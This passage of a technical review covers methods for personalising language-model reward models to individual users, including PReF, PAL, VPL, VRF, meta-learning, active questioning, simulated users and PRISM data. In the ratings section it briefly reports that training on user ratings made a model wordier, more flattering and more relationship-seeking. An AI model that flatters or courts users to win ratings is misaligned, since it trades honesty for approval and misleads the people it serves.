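Take Mia, who wants short, warm emails, and suppose that the two features are brevity and formality. The system starts with weights (0, 0), which give every reply the same score. Mia makes three comparisons, and each one reduces to the features of the chosen reply minus those of the rejected one:

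- (1, −1): she chose the briefer and less formal reply.
- (1, 0.5): she chose the briefer reply, although it was slightly more formal.
- (0.5, −1): she chose a reply that was somewhat briefer and much less formal.

One step of gradient descent adds a share of each difference to the weights:

new w = w + step size × sum of (1 − p) × difference

Here p is the probability that the current weights give to the choice Mia made. The weights start at zero, so p is 0.5 for all three choices. The differences add up to (2.5, −1.5), and a step of size 1 gives w = 0.5 × (2.5, −1.5) = (1.25, −0.75). Mia appears to like brevity and dislike formality.

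The system can now predict her choice between two replies it has never shown her. If one is briefer by 0.5 and less formal by 0.5, the reward gap is 1.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1, and the predicted chance that she picks it is 73%. If one is briefer by 0.6 but more formal by 0.8, the gap is 1.25 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.15, and the chance is 54% because the added formality nearly offsets the brevity.

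Three comparisons are too few to justify much confidence, but plain logistic regression would soon predict Mia's choices with near certainty. The weights (1.25, −0.75) already rank the chosen reply higher in all three cases, so scaling them up always makes her choices look likelier, and the regression would keep increasing them without end. PReF prevents this by penalizing large weights. With a penalty of half the sum of their squares, the best fit is about (0.76, −0.38), and the 73% prediction drops to 64%.

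Barreto and colleagues tested this procedure on the 500 held-out simulated users described earlier. The model had no access to the 13 qualities behind those users' tastes, so it had to learn its own features. About 30 comparisons were enough to adapt it well to a new user, and further comparisons helped only slightly. Real people would probably need to make more comparisons, since the simulated users never contradicted themselves.

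The better predictions also led to better replies. For each prompt, two larger Gemma models generated a total of 40 candidate replies, and the shared and personalised reward models each selected the reply it scored highest. The simulated user preferred the personalised model's selection more often than the shared model's, and the gap widened as the number of candidates increased.

Two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, predicted simulated users' preferences no better than chance when given ten of a user's choices in the prompt. This result may be a poor guide to how well they would predict a real person's preferences, because the simulated tastes included liking or disliking adverbs, which general knowledge about people does not help to guess.

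In another test, Barreto and colleagues used reward models trained on human preferences in place of users. They trained the features on all but one of these reward models, then fitted the remaining one from 50 comparisons. The personalised model matched or beat the shared one in most cases. The researchers had kept only pairs on which at least three of the reward models differed from the majority, so the gain would be smaller on everyday prompts.

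### What LoRe and PReF do differently

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weighted sum but requires each user's weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1, so each user is a blend of a few basic reward functions. This rules out Mia's weights of (1.25, −0.75). If brevity and formality were the only two functions, the closest LoRe could come is (1, 0), which ignores her dislike of formality. To capture that dislike, it would need a third function that rewards informality. It could then describe her as 62.5% brevity and 37.5% informality.

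The restriction keeps a new user's weights from growing without limit, but opposite tastes may each need a separate function. LoRe leaves a large existing reward model frozen and learns only a linear layer on top, so training takes little compute. Unlike PReF, it does not need several people to judge the same pair. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues reported 71% accuracy for new users with about four examples each. Two later groups that reran LoRe got about 63% and 60%, no better than a shared model.

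Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, using features learned entirely from simulated raters. Each volunteer chose between two replies to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights on those features, and the other 15 were between a personalised reply and GPT-4o's usual one. The volunteers preferred the personalised reply 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so the features carried over from simulated raters to real people. But the test did not include replies tuned to the average volunteer, so some of the gain may have come from changes that nearly everyone would have liked.

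It is unclear how many features are needed to describe people's tastes. Shenfeld and colleagues, using 40 comparisons per new user on PRISM, found little benefit from more than six features. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two did about as well as any larger number. Either people differ in only a few ways, or the available data are too limited to reveal other differences.

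### Ideal points and user types

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds on the ideal point, an idea from 1950s psychology. Each user has a point in the space of possible replies and prefers whichever reply is closer to it. If Mia's ideal email has 80 words, she prefers 60 words to 10, and 100 words to 300. A weighted sum would instead assume that if Mia likes brevity, a shorter reply is always better.

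In one dimension, the reward for an email of length L is −(L − a)², where a is the user's ideal length. The reward gap between lengths L and L′ is then

−(L² − L′²) + 2a(L − L′)

The unknown a multiplies a known quantity, as a weight multiplies a feature. In this simple case, an ideal point is equivalent to a weighted sum in which the weight on squared length is the same for everyone and the weight on length varies by person. PAL is more flexible because it also learns the space in which it measures distance, so that replies people treat as similar are close together.

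Learning a separate point for each user in a space with thousands of dimensions would take too much data. PAL therefore models every ideal point as a blend of a few prototypes. If the prototypes are at 50 and 200 words, Mia's 80 words are a blend of 80% of the first and 20% of the second. Sorting users into types is the special case in which each user's blend contains only one prototype. The system learns the space and the prototypes from the raters, then estimates only the blend for a new user. A user who has made no choices yet can start with the raters' average blend.

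Chen and colleagues show how the data requirements divide between raters and new users. For a simplified PAL with a linear map, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the extra error on new users is at most about

√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m)

where D is the size of the space, K the number of prototypes, N the number of raters and m the number of comparisons from the new user. The large D appears only in the part that shrinks as more raters join. A new user's share of the work depends on K, and a model with twice as many prototypes needs about twice as many comparisons from that user for the same accuracy.

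In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, one group of simulated raters always preferred the longer summary and the other always preferred the shorter. With two prototypes and ten comparisons per rater, PAL predicted 91.6% of new users' choices, compared with 92.8% for the raters in its training data. The task was about as easy as possible, because the raters differed only in which length they preferred and fell into two opposite groups.

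### Inferring the user without fitting weights

The methods described so far run a small optimisation for each new user. Variational preference learning (VPL), introduced in 2024, instead trains a network to infer a user's preferences in one pass. As Bose and colleagues describe it, an encoder takes in a user's comparisons and outputs a latent variable, a list of numbers whose meanings aren't set in advance. The reward model then scores a reply using both the reply and that list.

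The encoder produces a range of plausible latent values, and training adds noise by sampling from that range. This encourages the reward model to give sensible scores throughout the latent space, including at points that match no rater in the training data. VPL doesn't require rewards to be a weighted sum, but it assumes that the encoder can interpret a new user's comparisons because it has trained on similar ones from other people.

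VPL's encoder is faster than methods that fit weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports that the encoder takes 0.2 milliseconds per user, while those methods take between 83 and 114. The difference is trivial for one user but would add up to between 23 and 32 hours of computing for a million.

However, the encoder may make poor use of a user's examples. Bose and colleagues found that VPL's latent variable barely changed as they added examples, so its predictions hardly improved. With sparse feedback, VPL's encoder can also collapse and produce nearly the same output for everyone, which turns the personal reward back into a shared one.

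*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces P-RLHF, which doesn't use a separate reward model. It gives each rater a user embedding, a block of learned numbers placed before the prompt as if it were extra words. Training adjusts the embeddings and the language model together, using a personalised form of DPO. One version assumes that people share a core of preferences, so each embedding is a common part plus a personal offset. In another, each embedding is a blend of a few cluster centres, much like PAL's prototypes.

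Li and colleagues tested P-RLHF on ten simulated raters, seven of whom always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. For those three, the trained model wrote nothing. Li and colleagues count this as a success, because the shortest possible reply is the best one for a rater who always prefers shorter text, and the training data contained no empty replies to copy. It would be a failure for a real user, because someone who always picks the shorter of two summaries still wants a summary. The model can't learn from those choices how short is too short.

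P-RLHF also has no step for learning a personal offset from a new user's first few choices. For a new user, it uses the common embedding, plus any written profile the user provides. Part of its training uses the common embedding alone, so that the model still works when it has no ID for the user.

### Learning a good starting point

Mia's weights started at (0, 0), as if nothing were known about people in general. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, uses the raters to find a better starting point. The system treats each rater as a practice case. It adapts to a few of the rater's choices and is then scored on the others.

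Group Preference Optimization, an early method of this kind, trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict a preference from embeddings of earlier preferences. Meta Reward Modeling, the method that Cai and colleagues propose, applies meta-learning to the weighted sum. It looks for starting weights w₀ from which a single step of gradient descent works well for as many people as possible. For each rater i, an inner step adapts the weights to a few of that rater's choices:

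w_i = w₀ − α × (gradient of the loss on those choices)

An outer step then measures the loss of w_i on the rater's remaining choices and adjusts both w₀ and the features to reduce that loss. In the experiments, 10% of each rater's data went to the inner step and 90% to the outer one. A related method, FSPO, trains the language model itself this way.

Suppose that most raters like brevity and are divided on formality, so that w₀ is (1, 0). Mia chooses a brief, informal reply over a long, formal one, a difference of (1, −1). Starting from (0, 0), one step leads to (0.5, −0.5), which treats brevity and informality as equally likely reasons for her choice. Starting from w₀, it leads to (1.27, −0.27), which attributes her choice mostly to brevity. If Mia then has to choose between a brief, formal reply and a long, informal one, a difference of (1, 1), the predicted chance that she picks the brief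 one is 50% with the zero start and 73% with w₀. The second prediction is better if Mia resembles the raters, but worse if she mainly wants informal replies.

Meta-learning can neglect people with unusual tastes because a starting model that suits the majority gives the lowest average loss. Cai and colleagues therefore give more weight to raters whose preferences the model still predicts badly after adapting to them. They multiply each rater's loss L by σ((L − τ)/γ), where σ is the sigmoid function, τ is a threshold, and γ controls how sharply the weight changes around it. With their γ of 0.5, a loss 0.5 above the threshold is multiplied by 0.73, and a loss 0.5 below it by 0.27.

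On PRISM, the best version predicted 65.2% of new users' choices, a small gain over the shared model's 64.2%. In a slightly weaker version, learning each user's weights without a meta-learned starting point cut accuracy from 64.9% to 63.1%, which was worse than not personalising at all.

Accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users was about 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and the extra emphasis on hard cases had raised it by less than one percentage point. Much of that shortfall may be due to chance. If the model predicted every user's choices with 65% accuracy and each user were tested on ten comparisons, the tenth with the lowest scores would still average about 37%. Finding out whether the method really fails some people would require more test data from each user.

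### Keeping track of uncertainty

A single set of weights for a user doesn't show whether it came from 3 choices or 300. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* introduced variational reward factorisation (VRF) in 2026. VRF represents each user as a probability distribution instead of a single set of weights. The centre of the distribution is the best guess about the user's tastes, and its width shows how uncertain that guess is.

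An encoder turns each comparison into a small bell curve with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². VRF then combines a user's curves, giving more influence to the narrower ones:

μ_u = Σ(μᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²), and σ_u² = 1 / Σ(1/σᵢ²)

For example, if the curve for a clear choice has mean 1 and variance 1, and the curve for a vague choice has mean 0 and variance 4, the combined curve has mean 0.8 and variance 0.8. Each further comparison narrows the combined curve.

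The combined variance in this calculation depends on the number of comparisons and how clear each one seems, but not on whether they agree. For example, two choices with means of 1 and −1, each with variance 1, give a combined mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5. The variance would be the same if both means were 1. A user whose choices contradict each other can therefore seem fairly sure of wanting something in the middle.

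VRF next compares the user with a set of shared preference bases, each also a distribution with its own reward function. The bases closest to the user in both centre and width get the most weight, and the weights add up to 1. Because the bases come from all the raters, VRF can draw on other people's preferences when a new user has supplied only one or two comparisons.

The weights also affect how confident a prediction is. VRF measures how much the reward functions disagree about a pair of replies and shrinks the reward gap accordingly:

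P(u prefers y to y′) = σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

Here m is the weighted average of the functions' reward gaps, and v is the weighted variance around that average. Suppose a user's weight is split evenly between two functions, with gaps of 3 and −1. The average is 1, which would normally give a prediction of 73%, but the variance of 4 lowers it to 65%. If all the user's weight were on one function with a gap of 1, the prediction would still be 73%. This step partly makes up for the weakness in the combined variance, because contradictory choices tend to leave a user's weight spread over several functions.

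Shrinking the gap makes the system's prediction less confident but doesn't change which reply it predicts a user will prefer. It can still improve accuracy by reducing the influence of doubtful cases during training. On PRISM, VRF correctly predicted 61.6% of new users' choices, compared with 60.2% for a shared model.

The larger benefit was in calibration, or how closely the predicted probabilities match people's choices. The average mismatch on PRISM fell from 8.4 percentage points for the shared model to 2.7 for VRF. The mismatch also fell on Reddit summaries when each rater supplied 100 training comparisons, but rose slightly when each supplied 150, which fits the idea that uncertainty matters most when data are scarce. The calibration test included no other personalised model, so it can't separate the effect of tracking uncertainty from the effect of personalisation itself.

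### Users and tastes that the features miss

All these methods assume that a new user differs from the raters only in ways that the raters already differ from one another. For example, if PAL's prototypes are at 50 and 200 words, no blend of them can exceed 200, so a user who wants 400 will always get too few. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL won't generalise to people outside the range of its prototypes, and suggest that a future version could keep learning new prototypes.

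LoRe and VRF have the same limit, because their weights are also blends. Reward-feature models and PReF can give a new user a larger weight than any rater had, but they can't add a feature. Suppose a user who is still learning English rejects replies full of idioms, and the model has no feature for idioms. Informal replies tend to contain more idioms, so the system will raise the user's weight on formality. It may then write complicated sentences that are even harder for the user to read.

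Tastes that depend on context cause a different problem, because the system uses the same weights for all of a user's prompts. If Mia wants brief emails but detailed recipes, her email choices raise the weight on brevity and her recipe choices lower it. With equal numbers of each, the weight ends up near zero, and the system learns neither preference. The survey data discussed earlier suggest that this could be common, since most of the stable differences between people were specific to individual questions.

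The features depend on the prompt, so a model can learn that nearly everyone wants more detail in a recipe. It could also learn separate features for brevity in emails and brevity in recipes. But each new feature adds a weight to estimate from the same few choices, and the model will learn to separate the two only if some raters judge brevity differently in emails and recipes. The VRF paper leaves prompt-dependent weights to future work.

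A model can also merge two qualities into one feature when raters all weigh them the same way. Suppose every rater gives accuracy and politeness equal weight. The model can fit all their choices with a single feature, accuracy plus politeness. Now suppose a new user wants accurate answers and doesn't care about politeness. The combined feature gives a blunt, accurate reply the same score as a polite, inaccurate one. The model therefore predicts a 50% chance that the user will choose either reply, whatever weight the user has on that feature, and more comparisons from the user won't help.

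Chen and colleagues point out that raters for some datasets often have to follow strict rubrics, so their choices reflect the rubric's criteria rather than their own tastes. Even with only one prototype, which amounts to no personalisation, PAL could beat the best earlier model on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of choices between generated images.

Kang's theorem suggests that recruiting raters who disagree in more ways would help. Barreto and colleagues also note that developers can add features by hand for agreed standards such as factuality and safety. A separate feature for accuracy would let the system learn what the blunt user wants, but developers can add features only for qualities that someone has thought of.

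## How is preference data obtained when each person will give little?

Developers can learn more from a new user's few answers by choosing the questions well. They can also gather evidence from what users already do, and collect the data used to learn the shared reward features from other people, real or simulated.

### Choosing the next question

If Mia has already shown that she likes short emails, another question about email length adds little information. Active learning means choosing each question by how much its answer would reduce the system's uncertainty, and PReF applies it to user weights. Suppose the features are again brevity and formality, and Mia has judged 16 pairs of equally formal emails in which one was a unit briefer than the other. She picked the briefer email 13 times, which puts her brevity weight at about 1.1 but provides no information about her taste in formality.

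PReF tracks the evidence in a matrix:

H = βI + Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ

Here z is the difference in features between two replies she has compared, p is the predicted chance of her choice, I is the identity matrix and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights. With β = 1, both diagonal entries start at 1. Each of Mia's answers adds about 0.19 to the brevity entry, so after 16 answers it stands at about 4, while the formality entry is still 1. The uncertainty about a new pair is proportional to

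√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

Another pair that differs by one unit of brevity scores 0.5, while a pair that differs by one unit of formality scores 1. Two nearly identical emails, 0.1 apart on both features, score only 0.11. PReF therefore selects the formality pair to show the user. PReF can create useful pairs by finding the direction of greatest uncertainty and generating two replies that lie on opposite sides.

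When Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with language models simulating users, 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Their trial with 28 volunteers did not compare chosen questions with random ones, so it is unclear how much choosing the questions reduces the number needed for real users.

PReF's rule also has a weakness, because it measures uncertainty about the reward gap but ignores how predictable the answer is. If the gap could be anywhere from 5 to 9, the uncertainty is large, but Mia would pick the same reply more than 99% of the time anywhere in that range.

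In *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) present MPG-DPO, a method meant to avoid asking users questions that their past choices already answer. An automatic evaluator scores each reply on five qualities, including correctness and clarity. Suppose Mia once chose a reply that was 2 points more correct and 1 point less clear than the alternative, and another time chose one that was 1 point clearer and equally correct. Adding 1.5 times the first difference to 0.5 times the second gives a gain of 3 points in correctness and a loss of 1 point in clarity. Her choices therefore imply that she would accept that trade, so the method doesn't need to ask about it. No such sum shows whether she would give up 1 point of clarity for 1 point of correctness, so that question is worth asking.

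When the language model Kimi K3 stood in for the user, MPG-DPO's win rate was 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points higher than the best rival's on three tests. Every method could ask the same total number of questions. MPG-DPO retrains its own language model throughout, and the experiments did not test it with a dozen answers from one person.

Active questioning doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that choosing pairs by uncertainty barely improved on random choice when training a shared model with an online form of DPO. The paper attributes this to modern models producing replies varied enough to make random pairs informative. Active questioning has more room to improve on random choice in PReF, which estimates only a few weights for one user, because random questions can easily leave one of those weights untested.

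### Finding the best reply to a single request

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) introduces UserAlign, which has the narrower goal of finding the best answer to one request among 20 ready-made replies or 40 images. At each step, it shows the user the current best candidate and the alternative that could outscore it by the most under any preference weights consistent with the user's choices so far. It can stop once no alternative could outscore the current best by more than a set margin.

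UserAlign needs fewer questions because it treats every answer as free of error. Each comparison then rules out all the weights that would have favoured the other reply. This is a strong assumption, because if each answer matches a person's stable preference 80% of the time, ten answers will all match it only 11% of the time. If no weights fit every answer, UserAlign uses the weights that fit best overall.

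Pădurean and colleagues tested UserAlign on 960 people, some playing an assigned persona and others following their own tastes. The table shows how often those following their own tastes preferred the selected output to the model's default.

| Task | Comparisons per person | UserAlign's pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice | 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| Food advice | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% |
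| Images | 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% |
| Images | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% |

An output picked without asking any questions won only 42% to 44% of the time, so most of the benefit came from asking any at all. Once people had answered all the questions, UserAlign led random pairs by 9 points for food and 3 for images, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. Its lead was larger among people playing a persona, at 11 and 8.5 points, perhaps because a written brief made their answers more consistent.

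UserAlign also starts from scratch with every request. Ten comparisons may be reasonable for someone requesting a picture, but few people would make that many to get one dinner suggestion.

### Questionnaires and interviews

A fixed questionnaire can't adapt to each user, but the developer has to prepare it only once. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) gives every user the same set of fewer than 100 questions, each with several possible replies. Picking a favourite from four replies yields three comparisons at once. Because everyone judges the same replies, the answers have the overlap between raters that PRISM lacks.

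In FaST, GPT-4o reads the questionnaire, without anyone's answers, and proposes 20 qualities on which the replies differ, such as how humorous they are. A small language model scores every reply on each quality, which leaves only 20 weights to fit per user. Thonet and colleagues tested FaST on two sets of users simulated by GPT-4o. For ten characters in a fantasy game, it used 64 answers to predict the character's choice among three actions with 69.4% accuracy, compared with 63.9% for a conventional reward model trained on the same answers. For eight users with different tastes in explanations, it used 50 answers to predict the choice among four replies with 75.3% accuracy, compared with 72.0% for the conventional model. Accuracy in the second test was similar with only 16 answers. No real person has filled in either questionnaire, and the eight users are simple combinations of three either-or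 tastes.

Comparisons don't record the reasons for a user's choices, however well the system selects the comparisons. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who enjoys articles about tennis. That person might follow professional tennis or want to improve their serve. A few liked articles may fit both explanations, but a direct question would show which is right.

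In one study, GPT-4 interviewed people and then predicted their decisions on new cases. Depending on the version, it made up examples for the person to judge, asked yes-or-no questions or asked open-ended ones. The 388 participants each had five minutes, with no set number of questions. The topics were which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept as valid. Predictions based on the interviews were often more accurate than those based on labelled examples or a paragraph the participant had written, and participants reported that the interviews took less effort. The interviews also raised considerations that participants had not thought of beforehand.

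The advantage over a written paragraph matters because people describe their own preferences poorly. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how much they valued various qualities in general, and later why they had preferred a particular reply. The two sets of answers were only weakly related, although differences between conversations may explain part of that. Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with the instructions that PRISM participants had written for an ideal assistant. Replies that followed the instructions beat ordinary replies 61.9% of the time, while PReF's replies won 76.7% of the time after five comparisons. Language models judged the replies, so the gap might be different if the participants had judged them.

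An open question can also draw out more information than the task requires. If asked why he wants a long email, Tom would probably mention last year's reconciliation. The system could learn as much from that one fact as from many comparisons, but it would then also hold private information about his brother.

### Learning from what users do

Ordinary use produces evidence of a user's preferences without extra questions. If Tom adds two warm paragraphs to a draft email, the system can record that he prefers his version to the original and identify exactly what he changed. But he may also have corrected a date, which reveals nothing about his taste, and he will stop editing when the email is good enough to send. If he leaves a draft unchanged, it may be perfect, or he may have given up on it. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, consider explicit corrections too expensive to rely on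 at scale.

A follow-up such as "make it shorter" shows what the user wants changed and in which direction. But it may apply only to that email, and a system that treats it as a permanent rule will later shorten replies that Ana wanted in full. The number of follow-ups is harder to interpret, because a long conversation can mean either that the user is interested or that earlier replies failed.

Ratings are more explicit, but people use scales differently, and Ana's 60 may mean the same as Tom's 85. Comparing each person's ratings only with their own other ratings removes that problem. It doesn't correct for which replies get rated, and people may be more likely to rate a reply that delights or annoys them. A rating also captures a first reaction. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that training on people's ratings made a model wordier, more flattering and more likely to try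 to form a relationship with the user, all traits that people rewarded in short tests.

Clicks are the most plentiful signal and the least informative. A click shows that something attracted Tom's attention, perhaps only because it was at the top of the list. Developers can shuffle the order to reduce this effect, but a click still doesn't show whether he was glad he opened the page. Participants in PRISM-X also viewed systems that ask for preferences more favourably than systems that infer them from chat history or demographics.

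Some users give misleading feedback on purpose. Suppose a shared assistant writes emails at the average of the lengths its users request. Ana wants 50 words and Tom wants 250, so if both answer truthfully, they get 150. If Tom asks for 450 instead, the average rises to the 250 he wants. Ana can respond by asking for 0, but the emails will still have 225 words.

Using the median removes the incentive to exaggerate when people disagree about a single quantity. If Mia joins them and asks for 80 words, the median is 80 whether Tom asks for 250 or 450. But Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that no such fix works in general. When three or more options can win, every deterministic voting rule without a dictator sometimes rewards dishonest votes. Comparisons limit exaggeration, because a vote has no size, but they don't prevent it. Under the Borda rule, which pooled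 training resembles, users can help their favourite by voting against its strongest rival even when they like that rival.

Personalisation removes most of the incentive to exaggerate. If Tom's answers affect only his own weights, he gets 450 words when he asks for 450. If a million users share one model, his exaggeration would move the average by only 0.0002 words. Exaggeration is therefore mainly a problem in organised campaigns and in small groups that share an assistant.

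### What PRISM collected from real people

PRISM gives an idea of how much work people do to supply real preference data. Kirk and colleagues asked 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, to have six conversations each with AI models. Two could be about anything, two were about the participant's values and two were about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at each turn for the participant to rate.

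This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, or about 46 ratings per person. Each person made fewer comparisons, with a median of 19, because each turn yields roughly one choice of a winner. Participants earned £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, or about £10.50 each. That is around 55 pence per comparison, though the payment also covered a survey and written feedback. The later comparisons may be less informative because they are between two answers from one model, which are more alike than answers from different models.

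The design also limits what a system can learn from the data. Kirk and colleagues told the models to stay under 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings, which means a system can't learn from PRISM whether someone wants a page-long email. All participants spoke English, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. Singh and colleagues object that many of the prompts, such as a claim that the moon landing was faked, are unlike what people normally ask an assistant.

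### How researchers build simulated users

A simulated user can answer thousands of questions, and researchers have built such users in several ways. The simplest are in P-SOUPS, the dataset from *Personalized Soups* (2023), where each user has one fixed taste, such as a preference for explanations a child could understand. *Personalized Soups* trains a separate model for each taste and merges the models to suit a combination of tastes. Ten pairs of opposite tastes would require 20 models, whereas training a separate model for every combination would require 1,024.

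*PersonalLLM* (2024) simulates users with ten existing reward models. Each user's score for a reply is a weighted sum of the ten models' scores, with weights drawn at random. This method can produce any number of users, but Thonet and colleagues call the simulated preferences highly artificial. Tests on these users also unfairly favor methods that assume preferences are a weighted sum, because here they are exactly that.

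FSPO's simulated users are written descriptions. Singh and colleagues began with combinations of age, gender and location and generated 30 personas for each, 1,500 in all. For each question, a language model lists several viewpoints and then writes a reply from each. Another model reads a persona and chooses between two replies. It judges each pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers discard any pair where the order changes the choice.

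Most short persona descriptions don't settle every choice. A persona that never mentions food could prefer a vegan recipe one day and a steakhouse the next. In such cases the model picks a reply at random and adds a sentence to the persona so that later choices agree with the first. This lowered the average uncertainty of a choice from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, roughly the difference between a 66–34 split and a 97–3 split. The researchers also regenerated data when users disagreed too much, because a system can transfer what it learns from one user to another only if their tastes overlap.

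### Did FSPO carry over to real people?

Singh and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on these simulated choices, then recruited 50 real people. Each participant chose between replies to 9 questions. These choices went into the model's prompt as examples, and the participant then judged its replies to 11 new questions. Participants preferred FSPO's reply to the original model's 68.2% of the time. They preferred it 72.3% of the time when the other reply came from a model trained to imitate varied replies from the same dataset. The researchers kept the replies similar in length and format, so neither explains the result.

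Training on simulated users therefore produced replies that real people liked, at least for everyday questions such as requests for recommendations. The study doesn't show how much of the gain came from personalisation. In a test on simulated users, FSPO beat the original model 82.6% of the time, but ordinary preference training on the same data, without personalisation, beat it 72.4% of the time. The human study didn't include that ordinary version or test whether participants preferred replies based on their own nine choices to replies based on a stranger's.

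Singh and colleagues also report that FSPO predicted 82.8% of choices on PRISM, compared with 61.7% for a shared model. Other methods have reached 60% to 71% there. FSPO's result exceeds the 80% ceiling implied by the repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, though that rate came from different people and prompts. The FSPO result needs an independent rerun before anyone relies on it.

### Are simulated people too consistent and too stereotyped?

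Simulated users can be unrealistically consistent. Those in P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM never contradict themselves, and FSPO's procedure removes most contradictions. In one study, real people repeated their own choices only 68% of the time. A method developed on simulated users may therefore give too much weight to each answer from a real person.

Starting a persona from demographics risks stereotyping. Singh and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a video might suit a younger cook and a recipe book an older one. In response to this concern, they say that the random choices added to each persona can produce any combination of preferences, including ones a language model would not generate. This makes the users more varied, but it doesn't reproduce how tastes go together in real people, which a system must learn to infer one taste from another.

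PRISM-X offers the most direct comparison of simulated and real participants. Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants returned and talked to four models without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then played each participant in the same experiment, using that person's profile. The simulated participants ranked the models in broadly the same order as the real ones, but they were much worse at predicting what a particular person would choose, falling far below how well people agree with themselves. They also raised different topics from the real participants, resembled one another more, and were more influenced by a reply's position on the screen.

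Other studies find similar differences between how simulated and real users write. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated searchers averaged 37.5 words per message and real ones 12.8. Shown one message of each kind, a classifier could tell which was real 88% of the time, and rewriting the simulator's instructions hardly helped. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that simulated customers were too polite and volunteered everything the customer-service agent needed to know. Agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap between simulated and real behaviour. Combining simulators with complementary strengths was a first step towards closing it.

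There is evidence that simulated users can be good enough for some tests without being realistic in every way. AutoSim's simulator didn't write like a real searcher, but its judgements of which results were relevant agreed with those of NIST, the US standards agency. In PRISM-X, simulation was good enough to rank four models. These results are less reassuring for personalisation, which requires a system to understand a particular person, because a simulated population can be accurate on average even if most of its members are wrong.

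In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether the realism of simulated users matters for training. They trained copies of one small assistant against different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. Training against the usual kind of simulator, a language model told to play a user, brought no measurable gain, and people preferred the trained assistant to the original only 51% of the time. When the simulator had been trained on real users' messages, they preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time.

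Suh and colleagues used an automatic benchmark to explore the reasons. Giving the role-playing model personas helped, but not enough to match the simulator trained on real messages. Using a larger role-playing model made little difference. The realistic simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing, where its assistant met 12.9 percentage points more of the benchmark's requirements, and was not clear in mathematics or coding. Realism therefore seems to matter most on open-ended tasks, where people are also most likely to disagree. However, the experiment measured general helpfulness rather than fit to an individual, and language models supplied the training rewards.

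These results support using simulated users to develop a method and compare early versions, then checking the gains on real people. Singh and colleagues see simulated data as a way to launch a feature that has no users yet, with real preferences added as they arrive. But the best simulator in Suh and colleagues' experiment learned from hundreds of thousands of real conversations. Such records are often private, though a developer may be able to replace them with synthetic text generated under a privacy guarantee.

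## How does a system adapt to one user over weeks and months?

*Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) explains that a language model reads the text sent with a request, writes an answer and keeps nothing afterward. To remember how a user likes their emails, an assistant has to store that knowledge elsewhere, either as text to put in a later prompt or as numbers that alter what the model writes.

### Where a system can keep what it learns

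The simplest method, in-context personalisation, puts text D about the user in the prompt. The model's weights stay the same, but the probability of each reply y now depends on D as well as on the user's request x, so the system samples from π(y | D, x) instead of π(y | x).

D can be a standing instruction that Tom wrote, such as "keep family emails warm". An instruction covers only what he thought to mention, and people describe their own preferences poorly. D can also be a few of his past choices or edits, retrieved because they resemble the new request. Examples preserve detail, but the model has to infer what they have in common each time. D can also be a written profile that the system revises as it learns more. A profile is short because the system has already drawn the conclusions, but a mistaken conclusion can affect every later reply.

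Gârbacea notes two limits of prompts. A long user history has to be summarised to fit, which loses information, and a prompt can guide a model's surface behaviour but does not easily change how it reasons.

An adapter changes the model's calculations directly. A weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. The usual kind of adapter leaves them frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

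W′ = W + BA

In a rank-8 adapter, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain only 65,536 numbers. Training on Tom's data changes only A and B, and replacing them with Ana's A and B produces her model. If the adapter covers two such matrices in each of 32 layers, it has about 4.2 million numbers and takes up 8.4 MB at 16 bits per number.

The options differ enormously in size. The table assumes six bytes per word of text and two bytes per number.

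| Data kept for each user | Size per user | Size for 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 32 user weights | 64 bytes | 640 MB |
| A 500-word profile | 3 kB | 30 GB |
| 20 past comparisons of 500 words each | 60 kB | 600 GB |
| A rank-8 adapter | 8.4 MB | 84 TB |

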